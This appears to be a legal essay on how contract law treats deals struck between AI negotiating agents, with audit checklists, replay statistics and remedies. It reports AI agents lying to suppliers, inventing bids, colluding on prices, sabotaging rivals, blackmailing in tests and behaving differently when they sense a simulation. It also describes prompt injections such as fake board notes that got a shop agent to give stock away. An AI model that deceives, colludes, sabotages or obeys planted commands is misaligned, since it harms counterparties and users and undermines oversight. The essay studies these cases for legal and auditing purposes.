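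In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could profit by locking another party into "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". It also falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. A supplier who gave a discount because of that lie would have a claim for misrepresentation, not duress, since a buyer may lawfully take its business elsewhere. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 also invented supplier bids, and that it broke agreements with rivals.

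Claude Opus 4.6 took advantage of a shortage it had not caused. When a competing vending machine running on GPT-5.2 ran out of stock, Claude sold it chocolate bars at a markup that Futurism calls considerable and the blog Claude World puts at 22% to 75%. Most courts would treat this as hard bargaining because the seller had neither caused the shortage nor owed the buyer any stock. Maritime law is stricter when a ship is in danger. In The Port Caledonia and the Anna, an English case from 1903, a tug's master demanded "£1,000 or no rope" from a ship in danger, and the judge set the agreement aside and awarded £200 instead. The case gives little support for setting aside the chocolate sale, because running out of stock did not put the buyer in comparable danger.

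These results show that models can come up with coercive tactics, but not how often they would use them in real trade. Anthropic describes one episode and gives no rate. The instructions told the agents that all but the most profitable would be shut down, and few companies would write such instructions. Andon Labs found that Fable 5 often seemed to know that it was in a simulation and used this to excuse its conduct. Use of the tactics also doesn't increase steadily with each release. Andon Labs says that Opus 4.8, the model before Fable 5, had largely abandoned them. Fable 5 finished behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the tactics did not guarantee success.

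Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found no bargaining threats in its market experiment, though the sellers colluded to keep prices up, even without a private channel. In another experiment, three agents had instructions to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. They assumed the others were obstructing them and began sabotaging each other's work, and some locked their rivals out of the system. This conduct is closer to force than to a threat, and the agents were not negotiating a contract. Newer models reached truces more often, and Claude Mythos 5 did so in 98% of 120 runs.

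In older tests by Anthropic, models also resorted to blackmail, though in simulated offices rather than markets. A deal that a person accepted because of such a threat would be voidable almost anywhere. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing that behaviour.

### Pressure without a threat

Undue influence covers some cases in which the victim faced no illegitimate threat. The leading American example is Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District, a 1966 decision of the California Court of Appeal. Police had arrested Donald Odorizzi, a schoolteacher, on charges of homosexual activity, then a crime in California. By his account, he had gone forty hours without sleep when the superintendent and his school's principal came to his flat. They told him that if he resigned at once, the case would stay quiet, and that otherwise the district would dismiss him and publicise it. He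 signed a resignation, and a court later dismissed the charges.

The court rejected duress because the district had a right to begin dismissal proceedings. But it let him go to trial on undue influence, which it described as persuasion that overcomes a person's will without convincing their judgment. Undue influence requires both a susceptible victim and excessive pressure. The court listed seven signs of excessive pressure, some of which mean little when software negotiates.

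| Sign of excessive pressure | In a deal between agents |
|---|---|
| Discussion at an unusual time | Means little, because software trades at all hours |
| Agreement in an unusual place | Means little, unless one side moves the talks where the user can't see them |
| Insistence on finishing at once | Matters if it prevents an agent from consulting its user |
| Extreme emphasis on the dangers of delay | Matters if the warning reaches the user or misstates the facts |
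| Several persuaders against one person | Easy to arrange, since a company can run many agents |
| No independent adviser for the weaker side | Depends on what other help the user had |
| Claims that there is no time to get advice | Easy to find in the messages |

Even if the dealer's agent showed most of these signs, the bakery would have trouble with the other requirement. Odorizzi himself was exhausted and frightened. The bakery's agent may have a defect if it gives in after a hundred insistent messages, but the will of its owner, who was asleep, has not been overcome. The result could differ if the dealer's agent contacted the owner directly. An AI system can keep calling and writing for hours without getting tired, and a court would treat that pressure on a person much as it treated the superintendent's visit.

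### When the agent works for someone else

The other kind of undue influence involves trust, which users can be expected to place in the agents that negotiate for them. The main English case on it is Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2), which the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided in 2001. Most of the cases the court heard together concerned wives who had put up the family home as security for their husbands' business debts.

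A person can prove undue influence with direct evidence of what happened, or by showing that they placed trust and confidence in someone and that the deal calls for an explanation. In the second case, a court may infer that the trusted person abused the relationship, unless there is evidence to the contrary. The law assumes this trust without proof in some relationships, such as solicitor and client or parent and young child, but not between spouses or between a company and the users of its software.

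Marco Rizzi and Natalie Skead argue in *Algorithmic Contracts and the Equitable Doctrine of Undue Influence* (2020) that courts can adapt the doctrine of undue influence to contracts that businesses make through algorithms. The argument is stronger in one respect for negotiating agents, because a user who lets an agent close deals has handed over the decision, while a shopper can still ignore a recommendation.

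Since software is not a person, a claim of undue influence requires that the user trusted whoever supplied it. Suppose the dealer offers the bakery a free purchasing agent and advertises that it "works only for you", but has instructed it to accept the dealer's own offers at above-market prices. The bakery had reason to think the agent would look after its interests, and it paid $3,500 over the market price, so a court could ask the dealer to explain the deal. The advertisement and the instructions would also be good evidence of misrepresentation, which would probably be the easier claim.

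If the dealer's terms had said plainly that the agent favoured its own products, the claim would be much weaker. A customer who knows that a salesperson works for the shop can't usually claim to have relied on their loyalty. Similarly, in August 2025 the UK Supreme Court held that car dealers who arranged loans for customers while receiving commission from the lenders did not owe those customers a duty of loyalty, because each side in the sale was pursuing its own interests. One customer, Marcus Johnson, still won under a consumer credit statute, partly because the undisclosed commission was so large.

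That decision is an obstacle for anyone who claims undue influence against a platform. Users can trust software without expecting its developer to put their interests first, as when they trust a map to show the right road. But the car buyers in that case knew they were dealing with a seller. A company that says its agent represents the user, and agrees to bargain for them, invites more trust than a car dealer who also offers a loan.

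The dealer and the supplier of the agent may be different companies. Suppose an online marketplace provides the bakery's agent and secretly steers it towards sellers who pay the marketplace. The marketplace may have abused the bakery's trust, but the bakery's contract is with the dealer. Under section 177 of the Restatement, the bakery can't undo that contract if the dealer acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the undue influence, and gave value or materially relied on the deal. A dealer who paid for the steering would find it hard to meet those conditions. A dealer who only listed an oven on the site would probably keep the sale, and the bakery would have to bring its claim against the marketplace.

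Etridge addressed the same difficulty for banks. A husband may have misled or pressured his wife into guaranteeing his debts, but the bank wants to enforce the guarantee. The court held that a bank must take precautions whenever a wife guarantees her husband's debts, and more generally whenever the relationship between guarantor and debtor is not commercial. A bakery's relationship with a marketplace is commercial, so the rule would not apply automatically. But it suggests that a dealer who knows that a buyer's agent comes from a conflicted supplier would be sensible to make sure the buyer gets advice from someone else.

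### AI help as independent advice

The precautions in Etridge depended on a solicitor. The bank had to contact the wife directly and get written confirmation from a solicitor acting for her. The solicitor was to meet her without her husband, explain the documents and the risks in ordinary language, make clear that she had a choice, and check whether she wanted to go ahead.

An AI system could do some of this well, such as explaining an exit fee in plain words, calculating its cost, and answering the same question ten times. If the bakery's owner had asked an unrelated company's system about the oven, and it had replied that similar ovens cost $10,000, the dealer could use that conversation as evidence that the owner made an informed choice.

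It would not yet give the dealer the protection that a bank gets from a solicitor's confirmation, because an AI system has none of a solicitor's professional duties or insurance. In Etridge, the judges allowed the wife's solicitor to act for the husband or the bank as well, because they trusted solicitors to recognise a conflict and withdraw.

An explanation does not always free someone from another person's influence. The judges in Etridge recognised that a wife might understand a guarantee perfectly and still sign it only because of her husband's influence. Similarly, a user who believes the marketplace's agent always finds the best deal might ignore a warning from another system. Whether the advice made a difference is a question of fact, and a record of the conversation would help to answer it.

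The negotiating agent can't give this advice if the concern is that someone has biased it. A second agent from the same supplier would be little better. Even if the supplier is honest, the second agent may repeat the first one's mistake, because copies of a model often behave alike. In Anthropic's August 2026 study, 18 of 30 agents working on a game independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. A second opinion is more useful if it comes from a different model and a different company, and if the user sees it before the agent closes the deal.

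A lack of time to get advice doesn't prove undue influence. The airline refused to let Times Travel's director take the draft away to get legal advice, and the agreement still stood. In Odorizzi's case, the lack of advice mattered because he was in no condition to decide alone.

### The newsroom shop

Tricking the other side's agent is harder to classify. Journalists at The Wall Street Journal did this to Claudius, an AI shopkeeper that Anthropic had tested in its own office before moving the experiment to their newsroom. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), nearly 70 journalists chatted with Claudius and twice got it to cut every price to zero. The first time, they persuaded it to embrace its "communist roots". The second time, they presented fabricated notes of a board meeting suspending its AI supervisor's authority. Claudius also approved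 buying a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, all of which the shop gave away. The shop ended more than $1,000 in debt.

The shop was an experiment, so the journalists' tricks were useful. In an ordinary shop, the false board notes would be misrepresentation, because they contained a false statement of fact that led the software shopkeeper to cut its prices. Undue influence fits badly because the shop's owner had not placed any trust in the customers or been under pressure from them.

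Under the Restatement, a victim's carelessness doesn't normally defeat a claim for misrepresentation unless their conduct falls below reasonable standards of fair dealing. The customers therefore wouldn't normally win just by arguing that no sensible shopkeeper would have believed the notes. A weak agent's gullibility is less damaging to this claim than to a duress claim, which can fail if the agent missed an obvious alternative.

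The journalists' appeal to communism was closer to persuasion, and having many people argue with one shopkeeper is on Odorizzi's list. But the pressure fell on the software, so undue influence still fails. The owner's better argument would be mistake, since the customers must have realised that no shop intends to give away its whole stock. Even without a mistake, a customer who pays nothing and promises nothing has given no consideration, so there is no contract to enforce, and an owner who hasn't handed over the goods can refuse to do so.

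Weaker models are probably easier to deceive. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent made decisions using reports from four sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent's instructions did not warn it about lies, but it could detect them by comparing the reports. As the experimenters raised that rate, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. The lies came from a script, so the experiment does not show whether stronger models are also better at inventing them.

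### Planted instructions

An agent in Vaccaro's negotiations tried prompt injection, which means planting commands in messages. Like the board notes, this disguises who is speaking. If a message falsely states that the bakery's owner has approved a price of $13,500, and the bakery's agent accepts the price because it believes the message, the bakery has a good claim for misrepresentation.

Treating the trick as misrepresentation helps the bakery if nobody at the dealership planned it. A victim can usually set a contract aside for a material misrepresentation even if the speaker was honest. The bakery would need to show that the dealer was responsible for its agent's message, but not that anyone there intended to deceive. Some other remedies, such as damages for fraud, would require proof of dishonesty. Arguing mistake would be less convenient, because the bakery would generally have to show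 that the dealer caused the error, knew of it or should have known of it.

In an extreme case, the planted text might take over the bakery's agent so completely that it accepts whatever the dealer writes. That resembles physical duress more than persuasion. A contract is void when someone forces the victim's hand to sign it. The victim is then "a mere mechanical instrument", a phrase that LibreTexts' *Duress and Undue Influence* quotes from the Restatement. The bakery could argue that the dealer operated the bakery's agent and in effect signed for both sides. Courts have not settled whether that reasoning applies to software. Whether the contract is void or only voidable could matter to anyone who later buys the oven in good faith.

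The hardest case is one where the planted text only makes the bakery's agent reveal its $14,000 limit before an ordinary haggle. The bakery knew the price and the product, and nobody lied about either. It could argue that a false claim of authority made its agent disclose the limit, and that the disclosure raised the price. But the lie induced the contract only indirectly, so a judge might doubt that this is enough. A claim for misuse of confidential information would address the wrong more directly, although the usual remedy would be money and the bakery would have to show how much the disclosure cost it.

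## Auditing deals between AI agents against the legal tests

The bakery can complain about a planted instruction only if someone finds it. The owner sees a price and a delivery date, but the message that tricked the agent is in a log that nobody at the bakery has opened. An auditor who read the log might find it. The bakery could hire an auditor, the marketplace where the agents met could run its own checks, or a court could appoint an expert.

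Judges developed the legal tests for lawsuits, in which witnesses testify and each side can demand the other's documents. An auditor needs narrower questions and has to know where to find the answers.

### From legal tests to checks

| Legal test | What to check | Where the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Did the dealer's agent state the exit fee and its full cost before the deal closed? | Log |
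| Oppression | Could the dealer's agent change the fee? Could the bakery buy elsewhere? | Dealer's instructions, other sellers' offers |
| Harsh price | How high is the price ratio? | Log, market data |
| One-sided terms | Does the dealer accept a similar burden? Does the fee match its loss? | Contract, dealer's accounts |
| Special disadvantage | What did the bakery's agent get wrong? Could the owner have judged the deal? | Log, facts about the owner |
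| Knowledge | What had the dealer learned from earlier sales? | Dealer's reports and past logs |
| Duress | Did a message threaten to withhold something the dealer already owed? Was there another way to get it? | Log, earlier contract, market data |
| Misrepresentation | Does a message contain a false statement or a planted command? | Log, dealer's records |
| Undue influence | Who supplied the bakery's agent, and did a seller pay to steer it? | Supplier's contracts |

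An auditor can answer few of these questions from the log alone. The log can prove that nobody mentioned the fee, or that a message contained a hidden command. But if the dealer's agent wrote that another buyer was coming at noon, the auditor needs other evidence, such as the dealer's calendar, to check the claim. Each party's share of the surplus depends on both reservation prices, which are private. The table omits this share because a party may lawfully win most of the surplus.

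Still, an auditor who had only the signed contract would miss far more. *Agentic Commerce World* (2026) describes a simulated market that checks and records each action by the buying and selling agents. In that market, the final state of a transaction could hide errors that the step-by-step record revealed.

The auditor also needs records from both sides. In *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026), a theoretical study of automated pricing, Chupeng Xie argues that an auditor with data from only one side can't distinguish an honest disagreement about what something is worth from a buyer's mistake or a seller's opportunism. Both agents' logs contain the same messages, so the bakery lacks only the dealer's instructions to its agent and that agent's estimates.

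Some checks require an experiment. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) tests an AI buyer by presenting the same fees in different but economically equivalent ways. An auditor could do this with the service plan by showing the bakery's agent the original clause and then a version that states the cost of leaving in each month. If the agent accepts the first and rejects the second, it probably didn't understand the original clause, which would be good evidence of surprise.

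The dealer may also treat software differently from people. Kern (2026) points out in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot* that a car dealership controls which prices it discloses and through which channels, so even a buyer with a capable agent may be at a disadvantage. The auditor should therefore find out what a customer who phoned that day would have paid.

### Replaying the negotiation

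An auditor can measure what the weaker agent cost the bakery, which none of these checks does, by using replay, or running a recorded negotiation again with one element changed. Here the auditor would replace the bakery's cheap model with a stronger one and keep everything else the same, including the instructions, the spending limit and the documents each agent could consult.

The dealer's agent has to take part again, because its replies will change when the bakery's agent says something different. The auditor therefore needs the dealer's instructions and access to the same version of its model. A dealer may not want to show its instructions to a customer, but a neutral auditor could run both sides and report only the prices. A bigger problem is that developers retire old models, and a replay with the dealer's next model would be a different experiment.

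A single replay proves little, because a language model's replies vary from run to run. The auditor should run the negotiation perhaps 200 times with the stronger agent, and another 200 times with the original one. The second set is easy to forget. People tend to complain about deals that went unusually badly, so part of the bakery's loss may be bad luck that the same cheap agent would usually have avoided. The effect of the model is

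gap = (mean price with the original agent) − (mean price with the stronger agent)

and its standard error, a measure of how far chance could have moved it, is √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂), where *s* is the standard deviation of the prices in each set and *n* is the number of deals. Some runs will end without a deal. The auditor must report those too, since an agent can get wonderful prices by walking away from most sellers.

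Anthropic used the same method when it re-ran the book trades in Project Swap. According to the Swedish news report *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), instructing an agent to be ruthless improved its result by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading it from Haiku to Opus improved the result six times as much.

The auditor could also test whether the bakery raised its own price by revealing its budget to its agent. This would mean keeping the cheap model but removing the $14,000 limit from the agent's instructions. If the dealer's agent had planted a command, the auditor could delete that message and restart both agents from that point. The difference between the original price and the new one would be an estimate of what the trick cost the bakery, which it would need for a claim about its confidential information.

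Unlike ordinary accounting, replay can be distorted by the selling agent, which may recognise a simulation, as Fable 5 did in Andon Labs' tests. If the agent behaves better during an audit, the dealer will look more innocent than it was.

### The bakery's results

Suppose the auditor replays the oven negotiation. The replay results and the details of the service plan below are invented.

With the stronger agent, 188 of the 200 runs end in a deal, at a mean price of $10,900 and a standard deviation of $700. With the original agent, all 200 end in a deal, at a mean of $13,100 and a standard deviation of $500. The bakery paid $13,500, which is $2,600 more than the stronger agent's mean. The model accounts for $2,200 of that difference, give or take about $120, and bad luck accounts for the other $400.

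At the mean price of $10,900, the price ratio is 1.09, compared with 1.35 for the actual deal, and the dealer's share of the surplus is 48%, compared with 92%. If runs without a deal count as zero gain, the bakery gains an average of $900 with the cheap agent and about $2,900 with the stronger one.

The auditor then runs the other checks. The price check uses a threshold of twice the market price, taken from German and Austrian law.

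| Check | Finding | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Price ratio | 1.35 | No |
| Replay gap | $2,200 | No legal flag, but the owner should know |
| Other sellers | Three local dealers had similar ovens at about $10,000 | No |
| Exit fee explained | In the contract, but in none of the messages | Yes |
| Similar burden on the dealer | Dealer may cancel the plan for free | Yes |
| Fee compared with loss | Fee of $1,800, loss of about $600 | Yes |
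| Threats or planted commands | None | No |
| Claim that another buyer was waiting | Dealer's calendar lists the visit | No |
| Dealer's knowledge of past results | No reports yet | No, but check again after more sales |

The largest loss in the audit therefore produces no legal flag. The replay is good evidence that the bakery had the worse negotiator, but using a better one is hard bargaining, which isn't unconscionable in itself. All three flags concern an $1,800 fee that the bakery may never have to pay, and they don't prove that the fee is unconscionable. The dealer might have a good reason for it that isn't in its accounts, and a judge would expect a business to read its contracts.

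Two changes to the facts would alter the result, though neither would show in the signed contract. If the calendar were empty, the claim about another buyer would be false, and the bakery could argue misrepresentation regardless of the price ratio. If the dealer had a report that buyers with cheap agents nearly always missed the fee, the auditor would have evidence of a system of conduct like the college's in Productivity Partners.

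### Objections to the audit

Under the checklist, a replay gap is not a reason to undo a deal. If it were, dealers could fairly complain of price control, because an auditor's finding that the oven "should" have cost $10,900 would make every seller with a good negotiator appear to owe its customers money. The danger is greater outside court, where a cautious marketplace might block every sale above a chosen ratio. Sellers could evade that cap as easily as a legal limit, so the marketplace would do better to use the ratio only to decide which logs someone reads.

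The audit might also reward people for buying cheap agents. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) describes users as trading the quality of a decision against the effort saved. If the bakery could recover $2,200 whenever its agent bargained badly, it would have less reason to pay for a good one. The audit can avoid this by leaving that loss with the bakery. The flags on the exit fee concern what the dealer wrote and concealed, and a buyer with an expensive agent could raise them too. The replay mainly gives the owner a reason to upgrade. Even at $100 per negotiation, a better agent would be worth buying for a purchase of this size.

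Hindsight can also distort an audit. An auditor knows how the deal turned out, which an American court would disregard, and may have better models than anyone had at the time. The auditor can remove most of this advantage by using only the models, prices and documents that were available on the day of the deal. The result also depends on which model replaces the owner's in the replay. Using the dealer's own model measures the capability gap, while using an ordinary mid-priced model measures what a sensible small business could have expected, which is fairer if the question is whether the owner was careless. But no replay can prove that the dealer knew how weak its opponent was, because the dealer had seen only one negotiation, not 400.

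People can also lie about their reservation prices. The dealer's share of the surplus is 92% if it would have sold for $8,000. If it claims afterwards that it would have refused anything below $13,000, its share appears to be only 50%. The bakery has the opposite incentive, and can raise the dealer's apparent share to 98% by claiming that its own limit was $13,600.

Recording the limits before the agents bargain, as Anthropic did in its Project Deal interviews, prevents anyone from revising them afterward. Businesses could do the same with a cryptographic commitment, which fixes a value in advance while keeping it secret. Xie notes that a protocol could compute how far an offer exceeded a buyer's committed cap without revealing the cap.

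A user can still put a false number in the envelope, but an agent that obeys it will lose deals the user would have accepted. *Paying to Know* (2026), a proposal for markets in which agents buy verified product information, treats a seller's reserve price and a buyer's budget as hard constraints, and notes that the moment when a buyer walks away is informative about price. A dealer with a false floor of $13,000 would have to turn away everyone who offered $12,000. If it secretly lets its agent accept those offers, its other sales will show that the floor was false. Still, the auditor should treat surplus share as a rough estimate. The price ratio and the checks on messages don't depend on it, and the replay needs only the instructions that the agents actually had.

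### Screening millions of deals

The hardest objection to answer is that courts designed these doctrines for rare cases, and a test that works well on a few suspicious deals can fail badly when applied to a million ordinary ones.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that one deal in a thousand is exploitative, or 1,000 in a million. An automated screen that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would produce 900 correct flags and 19,980 false ones. About 4% of the flagged deals would be exploitative. If the marketplace cancelled every flagged deal, it would cancel more than twenty fair deals for each exploitative one.

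So a flag should lead only to a closer look. Software can cheaply search every log for planted commands, threats to break an existing contract, and fees that nobody mentioned. A person can then read the flagged passages, but only a few disputes would justify the cost of a replay.

Counting flags by seller also helps. If the screen wrongly flags 2% of honest sales, a dealer with 500 honest sales would have about 10 false alarms. If it has 60 flags, its system is worth checking, although the cause may be an innocent phrase that triggers the screen. Counting by seller also fits the Australian rule on systems of conduct.

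Auditors need to take more care with average prices. Xie cites a field experiment by Dubé and Misra on personalised pricing, in which a machine-learning system sets a different price for each customer. They estimated that it would raise profit by 19% compared with the best single price and reduce consumers' total surplus by 23%, yet more than 60% of consumers would pay less. An auditor would need to check both total surplus and how many customers paid more, because total surplus alone would hide the benefit to most consumers, and the count alone would make the system look good for consumers overall.

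Sellers will also adapt. Once they know the screen looks for a message about the exit fee, their agents will send one, perhaps buried among thirty others. The auditor can respond by testing whether typical buyers' agents act on the message, but this makes auditing a continuing expense. *Regulating AI-powered consumer contracts* (Lombardi, 2026) recommends human oversight and third-party audits. The article overstates the reach of the European Union's AI Act when it says the Act classes AI-based contract tools as high-risk. The Act lists particular uses, such as assessing credit and recruiting staff, and doesn't include software that negotiates the purchase of an oven.

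### Records an auditor could trust

Every check depends on records that a business could lose or edit. Financial regulators have dealt with this problem for years. Under MiFID II, the European Union's main law on investment services, a firm that uses high-frequency algorithmic trading must keep accurate, time-sequenced records of all its orders, including cancelled ones, and give them to the regulator on request. A companion regulation, MiFIR, requires investment firms to keep data on their orders and transactions for five years. Their transaction reports must also identify the people or algorithms responsible for each investment decision.

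These duties don't apply to a company that sells ovens, and extending them to one would not be enough. An order on an exchange consists of a price, a quantity and a few other fields, but to understand a negotiation, an auditor also needs the messages, the users' instructions and the exact version of each model. Keeping these records for every small purchase could cost more than it is worth, so a sensible rule might require full records only for deals above a certain value.

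The European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts model laws, has proposed broader duties in its twelve guiding principles for automated decision-making, which Rodriguez de las Heras (2025) lists in a presentation. Under these principles, decisions should be traceable and explained, the operator should bear the risks, and a human should review significant decisions. Traceability would help an auditor more than explanations would, because a language model can give a plausible explanation that had little to do with its choice.

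In April 2025 the European Law Institute (ELI) adopted model rules on "digital assistants", its term for AI applications that help consumers make contracts. The rules are meant to provide a clear legal framework that protects consumers, according to *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). They don't cover the bakery, because it is a business. A follow-on project with UNCITRAL, the United Nations trade law commission, covers deals between businesses too. It runs until March 2027 and is drafting standard contract terms that companies could adopt and regulators could use as a benchmark, according to *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*. A standard term could, for example, require both users to keep a copy of their agents' instructions.

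In June 2026 the American Arbitration Association, which runs private dispute resolution, launched the Legal Context Protocol with the company Integra Ledger and other partners (Cejvan, 2026, *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce*). The protocol is an open standard for attaching legal terms to a transaction between agents. According to the research firm Four Pillars, it is meant to record which terms applied, which country's law governed the deal and what procedure the parties should follow in a dispute.

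The Legal Context Protocol's own site argues that existing standards don't resolve disputes about the contract. Payment protocols move money, and identity protocols establish whose agent is buying and how much it may spend. The new protocol's highest level connects a deal to dispute resolution, escrow and compliance systems. The association has an interest in that level because it earns fees from disputes.

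With such a record, the bakery's auditor could prove which version of the exit clause the agents had accepted, and so settle some arguments quickly. The record wouldn't show whether the bakery's agent understood the clause or whether the fee was fair. Stone (2026), of the company SwarmSync.AI, states a similar limit in *ADRP*, a draft protocol for disputes between agents: a valid cryptographic proof doesn't establish that the parties have done what their contract required.

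### What a proof can cover

Xie's model of verification separates four kinds of evidence an auditor might have: proof of what the user authorised, which data the agent was allowed to use, whether the agreed code produced the offer, and whether later feedback belongs to the same transaction. When a claim about a price depends on the first three, Xie multiplies their coverage, so if each covered 90% of what mattered, together they would cover only about 73%.

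Even complete proof that both agents followed a fair rule doesn't guarantee a deal, because each agent applies the rule to its own estimate of value. Let *η* be the share of the value that the seller promises to leave the buyer, and *σ* the share that the buyer requires. The seller's agent estimates the value at *m*ˢ and the buyer's at *m*ᴮ. They can trade only if

(1 − *η*)*m*ˢ ≤ (1 − *σ*)*m*ᴮ

Suppose both users choose 20%. The dealer's agent thinks the oven is worth $14,000 to the bakery and offers it for $11,200. The bakery's agent estimates $12,000 and refuses to pay more than $9,600. Both agents have followed the same rule, but there is no sale. An auditor who saw only the dealer's offer might think the dealer's agent was trying to overcharge.

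Verification can also help the stronger side. Proof that the dealer's agent estimated a high value may persuade the bakery's agent to accept a high price, while proof that the dealer kept to a promised limit protects the bakery. Xie therefore expects sellers to provide too little verification when it mainly benefits buyers, and possibly too much when it helps sellers charge more.

If buyers can't check how a seller sets its prices, they give their agents strict limits and lose some good deals. In one of Xie's numerical examples, verification leads the seller to restrain its prices and the buyer to relax its demands, and the seller's payoff rises by 29% before the fixed cost of providing the proof. The model is theoretical, and Xie reports no experiment with real traders. But the result gives the dealer a commercial reason to accept an audit it might otherwise fight.

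### Telling people how good their agent is

Many of the bakery's difficulties began when its owner chose an agent without knowing how well it negotiated. Even if each agent disclosed which model it runs on, the name alone would be a poor guide to its skill, as Liang and Xu's results showed.

Disclosure to the other side could even be harmful. If the bakery's agent announced that it ran on a cheap model, the dealer could adjust its tactics. The dealer would also find it harder to claim ignorance under Amadio, but the bakery would give up a practical advantage for a possible argument in court.

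It would be more useful to tell the bakery, before it signs up, how the agent performs against a standard set of opponents. The developer could report the average price ratio, the share of loss-making deals, and how often the agent revealed its user's limit, and an auditor could repeat the test. According to Colliander, Anthropic's researchers compare negotiating agents with American stockbrokers, who must pass licensing exams and seek the best available price for their clients. They suggest that agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether the agent has understood the person it represents. That test matters because an agent can negotiate well for something its user already owns, such as a snowboard.

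### How an agent should treat the other side

Certifying an AI agent's negotiating skill does not establish how it treats the other side. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported, as Colliander relates, that Anthropic was consulting law firms on this issue to understand how lawyers press a client's case while respecting that the outcome should be reasonable. The company had also considered asking users to sign a document, much like a power of attorney, setting out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Anthropic declined to comment to the newspaper.

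Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. Claude may also be suspicious of other AI agents that act with ill intent. An auditor could apply the first rule by checking the dealer's log for lies, and an agent that invented a rival buyer would fail. But the rule doesn't settle whether an agent should stop pressing when its opponent is honest but incompetent.

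Lawyers' habits may not settle that question either. A lawyer who notices that the other side has miscalculated is usually facing another professional, who can be expected to catch the error or take responsibility for it. The bakery's agent may lack that competence. But an agent that went easy on every weak opponent would be disloyal to the user who paid for it.

Restraint may not worsen that user's results much. Colliander reports that warm, empathetic agents consistently did better than cold, ruthless ones in Vaccaro's negotiations, though not in Project Swap. A signed mandate could make the limits clearer by stating, for example, that the agent must disclose any exit fee and must not invent competing offers. An auditor can check both rules against a log. If the mandate only promised to seek a "reasonable" outcome, the auditor would have to argue about the $13,500 again.

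## What courts and regulators can do about an exploitative deal

The auditor's flags all concerned the fee for leaving the service plan, which is $1,800 although a customer's departure costs the dealer only about $600. If the bakery goes to court and wins, the judge must still choose a remedy. The owner would like to keep the oven, recover the $3,500 paid above the market price, and leave the plan for nothing, but no single remedy does all three.

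### Striking out a term or rejecting the contract

According to *Sliding Scales of Justice?*, California's unconscionability statute, section 1670.5 of the Civil Code, copies section 2-302 and extends it to every kind of contract. A judge can refuse to enforce any of the contract, sever the bad term (strike it out and enforce the rest), or limit the term's effect. The court in Carboni limited the interest term by cutting the rate from 200% to 24%.

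The California Supreme Court explained how to choose in *Ramirez v. Charter Communications, Inc.* (Justice Corrigan, 2024). Charter, a telecommunications company with nearly 100,000 employees, made job applicants agree to arbitrate. Angelica Ramirez accepted the agreement online when Charter hired her in July 2019. Charter fired her ten months later, and she sued for discrimination, harassment and retaliation.

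The court found three terms unconscionable. The agreement required arbitration for the claims that employees usually bring but exempted many of Charter's own. It shortened the time for filing a claim. It also required an employee who unsuccessfully resisted arbitration to pay Charter's legal fees, even if she had reasonable grounds for resisting. The court accepted a fourth term, which limited the questioning of witnesses before the hearing, because the arbitrator could allow more.

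The lower courts had refused to enforce any of the agreement, largely because it had several bad terms. Corrigan held that no particular number of bad terms is decisive, although a court becomes less likely to sever them and enforce the rest as the number rises. A judge should ask three questions, and the answers differ for the bakery's fee and its price.

| Question | Exit fee | Price of the oven |
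|---|---|---|
| Is the contract's central purpose unlawful? | No | No |
| Can the judge cure the problem by deleting or limiting a term? | Yes | Only by choosing another price |
| Would that serve the interests of justice? | Probably, unless the fee is part of a wider scheme | Doubtful after an honest haggle |

If the answer to the second question is no, the judge must reject the whole agreement, because a court can't add terms that neither side accepted. When Ramirez's case went back to the Court of Appeal, the judges doubted that severance could cure the imbalance, because deleting Charter's exemptions would have sent more of both sides' claims to arbitration than either had agreed to, as the law firm Severson & Werson reports in *Arbitration, Defenses To, Unconscionability, Severance Of Unconscionable Provisions, 1, 5*.

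The third question stops a business from using severance to rescue a scheme. Many contracts include a clause that calls for the court to sever any unlawful terms. Corrigan treated such a clause as evidence of what the parties wanted, but the clause doesn't bind the judge.

### Why the fee is the easier target

Suppose the service plan provides that the bakery "may leave at any time on payment of $1,800". A judge can strike out the last four words and the contract will still work. This also corrects the imbalance, since the dealer can already cancel for free. But striking out the whole sentence might remove the bakery's right to leave altogether.

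The judge could instead limit the fee to the dealer's loss of $600, but that would do little to discourage the dealer. Suppose 1,000 customers leave the plan and ten go to court. The dealer collects $1,800 from 990 of them and $600 from the other ten, for a total of $1,788,000, compared with $600,000 if it had charged everyone $600. Corrigan allows judges to consider this kind of incentive when they choose a remedy. But even if the judge struck out the fee for all ten customers, the dealer would lose only another $6,000.

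The price is harder to change because a sale needs one. The judge could choose the market price of $10,000, the stronger agent's average of $10,900, or the $11,000 that would split the surplus equally. Courts have occasionally set a new price, as in *Frostifresh*, but only after finding the old one unconscionable. If the bargaining was fair, a court can point to the earlier statement repeated in *Ramirez* that courts do not exist to rescue a party from its own poor negotiating or to correct such "errors or asymmetries", and a capability gap is one such asymmetry.

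The bakery has also already paid the $13,500 price, but not the $1,800 fee. Several American courts have treated section 2-302 purely as a defence, which lets a buyer stop paying but not claim a refund. The bakery can therefore refuse to pay the fee and wait for the dealer to sue. To recover part of the price, it would have to bring its own claim, probably for misrepresentation or duress.

### Giving everything back

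The usual remedy for a voidable contract is rescission, which cancels the contract from the start. The bakery returns the oven, the dealer returns the money, and each side pays for any benefit it had in the meantime.

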